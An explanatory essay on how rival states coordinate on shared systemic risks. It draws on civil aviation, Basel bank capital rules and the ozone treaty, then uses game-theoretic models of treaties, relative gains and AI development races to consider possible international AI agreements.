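# How rival states coordinate on shared systemic risks through standards and treaties

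## The problem, and three agreements among rivals

Rival states, some of which aim nuclear weapons at one another, have kept common safety rules in a few technical fields for decades. Chinese and American airliners fly under the same international standards. Banking supervisors in both countries start from the same method for calculating how much of its own money a bank must hold. Every member of the United Nations has accepted a treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944), the capital rules of the Basel Committee (established in 1974) and the Montreal Protocol (1987) are among the best-known of these arrangements, and people who want international rules for artificial intelligence often look to them as models. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies by outside experts, has a chapter on aviation and another on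 banking for that reason.

Each of the three agreements deals with a shared systemic risk, a danger that begins in one country or firm and can spread to harm many countries, including rivals. These dangers can spread in different ways.

Sometimes an accident involves several countries. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over southern Germany, in airspace that Swiss controllers were managing, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. No single government was in charge of everything needed to prevent the collision.

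A failure can also spread from firm to firm. Banks lend to one another and owe one another payments every day. When one stops paying, its creditors take losses, and lenders who cannot tell which other banks have been hurt cut lending to all of them. Some of these debts are owed to banks in other countries, so the trouble spreads across borders.

Another shared risk is damage to something that all states use and none owns, such as the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators, spread through the whole atmosphere wherever they escape and destroy ozone that protects everybody.

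The difference affects what a government can do alone. It can bar an unsafe airline from its airports and, at some cost, limit the country's dealings with foreign banks. But it can do nothing about a neighbour's refrigerants except persuade or press the neighbour to change them.

These cases all involve what economists call an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it and receive no compensation. In an invented example, a chemical plant earns its country $10 million a year and does $100 million of damage worldwide, including $5 million at home. A government that counts only the effects on its own citizens sees a gain of $5 million and lets the plant run, though the world as a whole loses $90 million.

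Governments deal with such costs through agreements that vary in legal force. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state usually joins in two steps. Its representative first signs the treaty to signal that the state intends to join. The state later ratifies it, formally accepting it as binding, often after a vote in parliament. Years can pass between the two steps, and some states sign but never ratify. A state that has accepted the treaty's obligations is called a party, and any other state is a non-party.

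A technical standard is a precise, shared specification of how to do, build or measure something, such as the distance that controllers must keep between two aircraft or the items that a bank may count as capital. Some standards are based on a treaty, as in aviation, and others are not. Agreed rules that do not legally bind states are usually called soft law, and they take effect only when each state writes them into its own law. Bank capital rules work this way. A bank in Frankfurt must follow them because they are part of European law, but a government that never enacts them breaches no legal obligation.

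### Civil aviation

By 1944 the war had produced long-range aircraft, radar and many new airfields, but the rules for flying between countries were still a patchwork of prewar agreements. Delegates from more than fifty states met in Chicago that November to write common rules, and 52 states signed the Chicago Convention on 7 December. It took effect in April 1947 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency in Montreal. Britain and the United States quarrelled over routes and fares and left most of those issues to deals between pairs of countries, but technical matters were easier to agree on. ICAO's standards now fill most of the Convention's 19 annexes. They cover subjects such as pilots' licences, weather reports and air traffic control, and national authorities apply and enforce them.

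Governments wanted more traffic, and they adopted the Convention to try to prevent a danger they expected that traffic to bring, not in response to any particular disaster.

The Soviet Union accepted its invitation to the conference but withdrew just before it opened, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland. It joined ICAO only in November 1970, when Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, had already been flying to New York for two years. A dispute over which government represented China complicated that country's entry. The Republic of China signed in 1944 and, after losing the mainland in 1949, held the seat from Taiwan for most of the next two decades. ICAO's governing Council recognised the People's Republic in November 1971, weeks after the UN General Assembly had done so, and Beijing accepted the Convention in February 1974. The system therefore ran without either of the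 two great communist powers for roughly its first quarter of a century, which weakens it as an example of cooperation at the height of the Cold War. Today ICAO has 193 member states. India and Pakistan have both belonged since the 1940s, through several wars with each other.

ICAO's latest safety figures, released in July 2026, cover scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes above 5.7 tonnes. In 2025 there were 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal, a rate of 0.11 per million. Deaths nonetheless rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that 260 of these resulted from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025.

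Annual figures this low vary considerably from year to year. ICAO (2025) put the accident rate at 1.87 in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024. The figures also depend on who counts. The airlines' own association, IATA (2026), found 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. That is far fewer than ICAO found, but IATA counted eight fatal accidents, twice as many as ICAO. Both sets of figures show that flying is very safe.

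It is hard to say how much of this is due to ICAO. The President of its Council, Toshiyuki Onuma, credits "ICAO's leadership of decades of collaboration among States and industry", but he has an institutional interest in that explanation. Engines, cockpit warning systems, pilot training and national regulators all improved over the same decades, and we can't observe how safe jet travel would have become without the Convention. The global figures also include domestic flights, to which the international standards do not directly apply.

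Common standards were probably necessary. An airliner cannot safely cross six countries under six sets of procedures, and without a shared system the lessons of a crash in one country would reach the others much more slowly. The Convention therefore deserves some of the credit, though how much is unknown. The world average in ICAO's own audits of how well states oversee aviation safety is only 69 per cent. Accidents are still very rare, which suggests that manufacturers, airlines and the stricter regulators deserve a good part of the credit too.

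### Bank capital

On 26 June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on exchange-rate bets. Much of the damage abroad came from the timing. Several banks had paid Deutschmarks to Herstatt in Germany that day and were waiting to receive dollars in New York in return. When Herstatt closed, it was late afternoon in Cologne and still morning in New York. Its agent bank there stopped paying out dollars, so the counterparties had paid their side of the trades and received nothing. Other banks then held back their own payments until they were sure of getting the money due to them, and for some days payments between banks in New York ran far below normal. Bankers still call the danger of paying first "Herstatt risk".

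In response, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich Western economies and Japan, set up a committee of bank supervisors at the end of 1974, which meets in Basel, Switzerland. The Basel Committee is now known for its minimum capital rules, which came in 1988, but its early work dealt with the narrower question of which country's supervisor is responsible for a bank's branches abroad. Capital here means the bank's own money, mainly what shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. The Committee has no treaty behind it. Its members agree on standards and then turn them into law at home.

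For the Committee's first 35 years, American, Japanese and European banks competed fiercely, but their governments were allies or friendly neutrals. China and Russia joined only in 2009, along with India, Brazil and others, when the Committee expanded twice after the global financial crisis. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. (The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.) Banking is therefore the weakest of the three cases as evidence that hostile states can write rules together. It is better evidence that a rising power may adopt rules that others wrote without it.

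The usual measure of success is the common equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is a bank's best-quality capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. A bank with $100 billion of loans weighted at 50 per cent has $50 billion of risk-weighted assets, so if it has $6.7 billion of common equity, its ratio is 13.4 per cent.

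That was the average for 116 large international banks at the end of 2024, up from 13.0 per cent six months earlier, according to Investment Executive's *Global banks bolster capital positions*, which reported the Committee's data. All 116 met the full requirements of Basel III, the version of the rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee's next monitoring report, *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*, found the ratios stable. The ratio for large euro-area banks was higher, at 15.99 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, almost unchanged from a year earlier, according to the European Central Bank, or ECB (2026).

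The Committee can take credit for the common measure and for setting a minimum for national rules, but not for the whole 13.4 per cent. The Basel III minimum for common equity is 4.5 per cent, or 7 per cent with the standard buffer. Banks stay well above that partly because national supervisors ask for more and partly because investors have been wary of thinly capitalised banks since 2008. The rules are meant to reduce bank failures, but the ratio measures only how much capital banks have to absorb losses. Credit Suisse reported a ratio of 14.1 per cent at the end of 2022 and collapsed within three months.

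### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere, some 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Frank Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs threatened it. These gases are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

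Governments argued over this for a decade. In March 1985 twenty states signed the Vienna Convention, which committed its parties to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements of a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which put binding limits on CFCs and took effect at the start of 1989.

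The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified the Protocol in 1988, during the Cold War, so both superpowers were parties from the beginning. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to help developing countries with the costs. By 2009 every UN member had ratified it, the first time this had happened with a UN treaty. The Protocol now has 198 parties, including the European Union.

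The return of ozone to its level of 1980, before the Antarctic hole appeared, is the most important outcome and the slowest to arrive. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency) gives about 2066 for the Antarctic, 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world, if current policies stay in place. Those dates come from the 2022 edition of a scientific assessment published every four years, and are due for replacement. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency's page for the new edition, already has the executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

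The date for Antarctic ozone recovery may be slipping, though the change is small enough to be rounding. Axios's *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) reported that NASA and NOAA scientists put it around the late 2060s. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gave an estimate of the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was one of the mildest in two decades. Its mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, averaging about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, attributes this mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps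 cold air over Antarctica each winter. Nothing had gone wrong with the treaty between the two seasons. WMO (2025) likewise attributed the small hole of 2024 partly to natural variation.

Credit is easier to assign here than in aviation or banking, because scientists can measure the links between the rule and the result. Governments ended nearly all production of CFCs for the uses that the treaty controls. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, and by WMO's figures about a third of the excess over earlier levels has since gone. With less chlorine there, less ozone is destroyed. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if the chemicals were still at their peak. *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), from the International Ozone Commission,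 treats it as well established that the Protocol has greatly reduced past and future depletion. Some decline would have come without a treaty, since the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But worldwide CFC use was growing again by the mid-1980s, and it is hard to see what else would have brought it close to zero.

The treaty also has measurable gaps. It exempts feedstocks, chemicals used to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that feedstock emissions are now slowing recovery. The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth reports in *Repair delayed* (2026) that feedstocks and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade.

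### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present these are models that can write software, carry out research tasks and operate computers on a user's behalf. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Governments have begun to discuss these systems as a shared systemic risk because the harm can spread beyond the developer's country. Microsoft gives the example of someone in a second country misusing a system to hurt people in a third, or in several at once if the misuse is a cyberattack. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report with one leader in Beijing and one in Cambridge, describes how harm could also spread between sectors. Energy, transport, finance and communications increasingly rely on AI components, so a fault in one may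 cascade into the others. The report concludes that no country can protect itself by its own rules alone. It also cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count grows with press attention as well as with harm, and most of the incidents were nowhere near catastrophic. The worry about frontier AI rests more on what the next systems may be able to do, though incidents in 2026 have made it less hypothetical. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI, and Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting.

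## Why rivals sometimes gain by agreeing

There is no world government to make states keep their word, so an agreement between rivals lasts only if each expects to do better inside it than outside. That depends mostly on the kind of problem they share. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for the common kinds.

### Coordination and the prisoner's dilemma

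In a coordination game, each player wants to do what the others are doing. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. Once everyone in a country keeps right, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a fatal crash, so the rule needs little policing. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone keeping left is also an equilibrium. The hard part is getting everyone to the same equilibrium, and sometimes moving them out of a bad one.

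A prisoner's dilemma is worse. Each actor does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019) gives these two conditions for social dilemmas in general.

Countries have often missed their climate targets. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20 per cent by 2005. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that they had instead risen by 32 per cent by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg had each pledged to meet the target, and none did. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, Canada agreed to cut its emissions by 6 per cent from their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30 per cent above its target.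 In each case, the country that cut emissions bore the cost, while nearly all the benefit went to others.

In *The Paris Agreement* (2016), the economist Scott Barrett calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", and advises negotiators to look for agreements that rely on coordination.

Some laboratory evidence supports that advice. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, had groups of five people vote on which of two games to play. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation paid each player 10 a round and no cooperation paid 5. In one version of the experiment, the alternative paid at most 8, but contributing became worthwhile once three other players contributed. Only half the groups switched to the alternative, but every group that did reached full cooperation. The rest stayed in the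 prisoner's dilemma and earned less. Volunteers in a card game may behave differently from governments, but the result suggests that a modest rule that players want to keep can work better than an ambitious one that they don't.

### How many states a treaty can hold

A treaty can help with a prisoner's dilemma even when nobody can enforce it. Barrett published a simple model of this in 2016, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) presents it in lecture slides.

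In the model, N identical states each have one unit of money. A state can keep its unit or spend it on protection that is worth b to every state, including itself. Each state ends up with b for every state that spends, plus 1 if it kept its own unit. The model assumes that b is less than 1 but b times N is more than 1, so spending a unit leaves the state that spends it worse off but the group better off.

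With N = 20 states and a return to every state of b = 0.15 per unit spent, each state ends up with 1 if nobody spends and 20 × 0.15 = 3 if they all do. But a state that spends gives up 1 and gets back only 0.15 from its own contribution, so it loses 0.85 whatever the others do. If the other 19 all spend, the one that holds back gets 3.85. Every state reasons the same way, so none spends and each ends up with 1.

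If the states can write a treaty, they decide in three stages. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to spend, and finally each outsider decides for itself. We can solve this by working backward from the last stage.

Outsiders never spend, for the reason just given. Members spend only if they gain as a group. Six members would each get 6 × 0.15 = 0.90 from spending, less than the 1 they could keep, so they would not spend. Seven members would each get 1.05, so they would. In general, a treaty needs more than 1/b members, and here 1/b is 6.67.

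At the first stage, each of the seven members stays because it knows that if it left, the other six would stop spending and it would have 1 instead of 1.05. With eight members, each would get 1.20, but one that left would get 2.05 because the other seven would keep spending. The treaty therefore settles at seven members with 1.05 each, while the 13 outsiders have 2.05 each.

Everyone is better off than they would be without a treaty, though every member would rather be an outsider. Game theorists call this pattern chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The total gain is 14 units out of a possible 40.

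The model also implies that fewer states join a treaty when more is at stake. If b is 0.06, 17 of the 20 states join, but full cooperation would gain each state only 0.2. If b is 0.6, full cooperation would gain each state 11, but only two join. When protection is very valuable, a couple of states will provide some of it whatever the others do, so the others can safely stay out.

In experiments, people cooperate more than pure self-interest would predict, according to the Ruhr University Bochum slides. Jagers and colleagues cite ample evidence that most people will cooperate if others do, but warn that this willingness becomes less reliable as the number of actors grows, because it is harder to watch what everyone is doing.

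Cooperation is much easier to sustain between just two states. Let N be 2 and b be 0.6. If both spend, each gets 1.2, and if neither does, each has 1. Since 1/b is 1.67, the treaty needs both states. Neither can leave and free-ride, because the other would stop spending too. This depends on each state being able to see whether the other is spending, which the model assumes.

Two states can also punish each other directly over time. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses this to explain why trade deals are easier than climate deals. A trade agreement among many countries consists of many two-country bargains, so a country that faces a new tariff can impose one on the offender alone. It can't target a single country by emitting more carbon dioxide, because the emissions affect every country.

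Agreements between rival states should be easier to enforce when the states expect to deal with each other for a long time. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) points out that the same expectation can also delay agreement. States first have to bargain over the terms, and the longer they expect a deal to last, the more they gain by holding out for better terms.

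### Aviation, banking and ozone

Most aviation standards solve coordination games. In the 2002 collision over southern Germany, a controller told the Russian crew to descend while their cockpit's collision-avoidance device issued a command to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, also descended, following the command from their own device. If both crews had followed the same rule, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. Nobody gains by following a different rule from everyone else, so rivals have little reason to cheat.

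States may still disagree about which standard to share. China assigns cruising heights in metres while most countries use feet, so crews who cross its border work from a conversion table. Other parts of aviation safety, such as inspecting airlines, are not coordination problems. A government can save money by inspecting badly, but the people who then fly on unsafe planes are mostly its own citizens, so it has a reason to inspect well even without an agreement.

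Governments' incentives are more mixed when it comes to bank capital. Every country with large banks gains when other countries' banks are sound, because failures spread. But each government is also tempted to let its own banks hold slightly less capital so that they can win business. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 10 per cent and lenders accept 3 per cent. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $8 of its own capital and borrows the rest pays $3.56 a year for the money. With $4 of capital, it pays $3.28. This overstates the difference somewhat, since investors in a safer bank should accept lower returns. Still, on large loans to good customers, a difference of 28 cents per $100 can determine which bank gets the business.

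Setting bank capital rules is close to a prisoner's dilemma, and Jagers and colleagues mention the danger of a race to the bottom, in which a few defectors make it harder for everyone else to keep strict rules. The dilemma is milder than in climate change, though, because when a thinly capitalised bank fails, its home government usually bears much of the cost. This limits the temptation to loosen the rules, and a country may want strict ones even if others are lax.

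The ozone layer looks like the purest prisoner's dilemma, since nobody can exclude a free-rider from it. For the United States it was nothing of the kind. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated what controls on CFCs would cost the country and what they would save, mainly in deaths from skin cancer. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, set out the figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), in billions of 1985 dollars:

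| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Sunstein bases his argument on the bottom row. The United States stood to gain about 65 times its costs even if no other country acted. In Barrett's terms, b was far above 1, and a state in that position acts regardless of what the others do. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, which American officials expected to cost the country more than it would gain.

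The benefits are much less certain than the table suggests. They run well into the 22nd century and depend on the monetary value assigned to lives saved far in the future. Some CFC production might also have moved abroad if the United States had acted alone. But even a tenth of the estimated benefit of acting alone would have been more than six times the cost.

This doesn't explain why nearly two hundred other states joined. A poor country that wanted cheap refrigerators had much less reason to give up CFCs. The Protocol gave such countries more reason to join by banning trade in CFCs with non-parties and paying developing countries to take part. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the trade ban with turning joining into a coordination game, in which membership became more attractive with every state that joined. I think Sunstein better explains why the United States wanted a treaty, while Barrett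 better explains how it came to include everyone.

### When a rival gains more

These sums all assume that a government cares only about how much its own country gains. Many scholars of international relations doubt this. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state must also worry about how much its partners gain, because a partner may later become an enemy and could spend the extra wealth on weapons. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it richer. For example, if a deal gives one country 3 and its rival 5, the first country's government will turn it down if it cares only about the gap between them, because the gap shifts by 2 in the rival's favor.

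Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this worry is strongest when there are only two states and weakens quickly as the number grows. Suppose the example included eight more countries that the deal didn't affect. The country that gains 3 would still fall behind its rival, but it would move ahead of the other eight. If it refused, the rival might make a similar deal with one of those eight, and the country that refused would then fall behind both. Snidal also argued that the worry matters less when the joint gains are large.

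His reply works well for aviation and ozone, where the agreements have nearly two hundred members and hardly anyone can turn a rival's safer airspace or thicker ozone layer into a military advantage. It is much less reassuring when two states of similar strength lead a technology with military uses. A treaty between only two states is easier to sustain in Barrett's model, but having only one rival also makes each state care most about what the other gets.

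### The dispute over AI

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding disaster, from 0 to 1. Safety slows development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with a payoff of 0.

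Suppose two developers have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and both start with safety of 0.9. The developer with the higher capability minus safety leads, so the stronger one is ahead, with 0.1 against −0.1. The weaker one can take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.6, and the stronger one can retake it by cutting to 0.7. If losing is worth nothing to either developer, even when the winner's system is safe, the weaker one will cut its safety almost to zero, because it prefers a tiny chance of winning safely to no chance. The stronger one can then stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to about 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

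The result depends heavily on how hostile the developers are to each other. If each values the other's safe success at half its own, the weaker developer stops undercutting the leader on safety when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. These figures come from invented inputs and are not a forecast, but they show how developers can neglect safety even when they all fear the same disaster. The model also assumes that a disaster would harm every developer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that skips safety moves faster but bears the risk itself, which gives it more reason to be careful.

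People disagree about whether governments are really in a race like this, and much of the disagreement comes down to a few beliefs, which another invented example illustrates. Two states can each race or hold back. For each state, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100. A state that races alone wins. Racing carries some risk of catastrophe, and slightly more if both states race. The table gives the average result for one state.

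| What the state believes | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances; danger 5% if one races, 7% if both | 0 | 5 | −7 | −15 |
| Even chances; danger 20% if one races, 25% if both | 0 | −10 | −25 | −30 |
| It has a 90% chance of winning; danger 5% or 7% | 0 | 5 | 1 | −15 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer a joint halt to a joint race. People who see the race this way believe the danger is real but small enough to accept for the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this structure in the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people). It rejects that case, arguing that advocates overestimate the prize, that racing adds to the danger, and that one state's racing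 makes its opponents more likely to race.

With the higher danger in the middle row, the situation becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. Even a certain win is not worth the risk, so each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too. If it expects the other to race, it races as well, because the worst result is to lose and still face a catastrophe. In this example the change comes at a danger of 10 per cent, where the expected loss from catastrophe equals the value of the prize. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) takes roughly this view, describing the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

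In the bottom row, the danger is as low as in the top row, but the state expects to win. It therefore prefers a race to a joint halt, even if it fully trusts its rival. The rival, with a 10 per cent chance of winning, would be 15 better off with a halt, so the leader can dismiss any proposal to stop as an attempt to catch up. An agreement would have to offer the leader something else, or come after its lead had shrunk or its estimate of the danger had risen. At the danger levels of the middle row, even a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would prefer a joint halt.

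*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner gains a large enough advantage, competitors race however bad the shared disaster would be. The example can show one way this happens. Suppose that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which stays at 20 per cent. A state that expects its rival to race gets −20 by racing and −30 by holding back. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the figures are −200 and −210. Racing is still better by 10, because the state faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, but the gain from stopping together rises from 20 to 200.

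Rivals may also share a fear that is too vague to act on. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, studied when a threshold for disaster turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If countries know where the threshold is, and each can see that its own restraint will keep the world on the safe side, restraint is in its interest. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that Barrett and Dannenberg found, in theory and in experiments, that the prisoner's dilemma returns when players don't know where the threshold lies. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold's value before groups act together.

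Nobody can locate a threshold for AI nearly that precisely, or show that there is a single one. Two governments could both believe that some future system would be catastrophic and still each decide that the next one is safe to build.

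## How a few powerful states strike the first deal

The first agreements on aviation and banking grew out of bargains between the United States and Britain. The first agreement on ozone grew out of a bargain between the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Other states then joined on terms they had done less to shape. Each bargain succeeded partly because the negotiators agreed to leave some disputed issues out.

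### Chicago, 1944

At the time of the Chicago conference, the United States had most of the world's transport aircraft. Britain had built bombers and fighters during the war while American factories supplied the transports, so British airlines would begin the peace far behind. The US delegation, under Adolf Berle of the State Department, wanted airlines to decide how often to fly and how many seats to sell. Lord Swinton's British delegation wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, *Time* magazine reported that Churchill's government feared an American monopoly of world flying. Australia and New Zealand went further and proposed that a single international body own and run the main long-distance services, but the idea won little support.

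Airliners in 1944 had to refuel on long journeys, and Britain's one strong bargaining advantage was its control of many of the best places to stop, such as Newfoundland, Bermuda and India. The Americans could build the aircraft, but they needed British permission to land them in much of the world.

The delegates broke the dispute into five "freedoms of the air" to make it manageable. The first two let an airline fly over another country and land there to refuel. The third and fourth let it carry passengers from its own country to another and back. Most of the fight was over the fifth, the right to carry passengers between two foreign countries along the way. For example, an American airline flying from New York to Cairo by way of London would want to sell seats from London to Cairo, but British airlines wanted those passengers for themselves.

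Canada offered a compromise in which each airline would begin with a limited number of flights and could add more if it kept its aircraft well filled. The two sides nearly agreed, but differed over how to apply this to fifth-freedom traffic. Late in November Roosevelt warned Churchill that Congress would not feel generous about Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies, if Britain blocked an air agreement, but Churchill still refused.

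Meanwhile, the technical subcommittees made progress on subjects such as weather reports. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and a US delegate, joked to reporters that everybody was against bad weather. The delegates on these subcommittees also disagreed, but none of them expected their country to lose an industry because of how forecasts were formatted.

The conference therefore adopted the technical part and gave up on the rest. Under the Convention, each state controls its own airspace, and foreign airlines need that state's permission to run scheduled flights there. Two optional agreements dealt with the freedoms. Many states accepted the one that covers overflight and refuelling, though Russia and China still have not. Few accepted the one with all five freedoms, and the United States itself abandoned it in 1946.

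The United States and Britain agreed on rules for air services between them in Bermuda in February 1946. Britain dropped its demand for fixed limits on flights, and the United States let airlines agree fares among themselves, subject to both governments' approval. Britain was waiting for Congress to approve a large loan, which weakened its bargaining position. Other pairs of countries copied the Bermuda agreement for decades.

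### Basel, 1987–88

The pressure for common bank capital rules came from the US Congress. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The largest American banks had lent more than twice their capital to developing countries, so widespread default could have ruined the banks. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors, many members saw the request as a bail-out for reckless banks. Congress approved the money in 1983 but required American regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks and to press other countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

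That second instruction was a response to American banks' complaint that they would lose business to foreign competitors, especially the Japanese, if only American rules became stricter. By the end of 1986, Japanese banks held about a third of international bank assets, while American banks held less than a fifth.

The Basel Committee made little progress on capital for several years because its members could not agree on what counted as capital. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, turned to the Bank of England. The British already weighted assets by risk when they judged a bank's capital, and they did not want the European Community to settle on a method that suited them less well. In January 1987 the two countries published a joint proposal that set out a common definition of capital and common risk weights but did not specify a minimum ratio.

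The United States and Britain were only two of the Committee's twelve countries, but their proposal had force because they controlled foreign banks' access to New York and London. A foreign bank that wanted to open or buy a business in either city needed approval from the local authorities, who could ask whether it met the new standard. The French and Germans resented the manoeuvre, but a rule covering both cities would affect their banks whether or not they took part. Japan negotiated with the Americans and British during 1987. The whole Committee published a draft that December and issued the final agreement, now called Basel I, in July 1988. It set a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, to be met by the end of 1992.

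Japan got a valuable concession for its banks, which owned large blocks of shares in other Japanese companies, bought long ago at low prices. The agreement let them count 45 per cent of the unrealised gain on those shares as capital. For example, a bank that had paid ¥100 billion for shares now worth ¥500 billion had a gain of ¥400 billion and could count ¥180 billion of it. If share prices halved, the gain would shrink to ¥150 billion and the part it could count to ¥67.5 billion, a fall of more than 60 per cent. Tokyo share prices did fall, by over 60 per cent, between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992.

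The German supervisors had the opposite objection and wanted capital to mean little more than shareholders' money. They won a rule that at least half of the 8 per cent had to meet that strict definition. The Committee left deposit insurance, taxes and accounting rules alone, although all three affect how cheaply a bank can lend.

### Who gained from the Basel rules

In *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) and *Between Power and Purpose* (1992), the American political scientist Ethan Kapstein interpreted the agreement as a solution to a shared problem, the race to the bottom in bank capital. The debt crisis convinced officials in several countries that banks had too little capital. The United States and Britain then used their financial power to get the others to accept a rule that made the whole system more stable.

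Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors rejected this in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998). In their account, Congress faced voters who were angry about rescuing banks and wanted them regulated, and banks that did not want to bear the cost. An international rule let politicians satisfy both groups by imposing much of the cost on foreign banks, particularly Japanese ones. Japan would have preferred no agreement, they argue, but could not refuse because its banks' access to New York and London was under threat.

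Kapstein also thought that the United States and Britain had applied pressure. The two accounts differ on whether Japan and the others ended up better off than they would have been without a deal.

The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors. Congress told regulators to press other countries before the Committee had any common plan, the members made little progress while talks were voluntary, and they agreed quickly once two of them could shut the others out. A proposal that plainly benefited everyone would probably not have needed such pressure.

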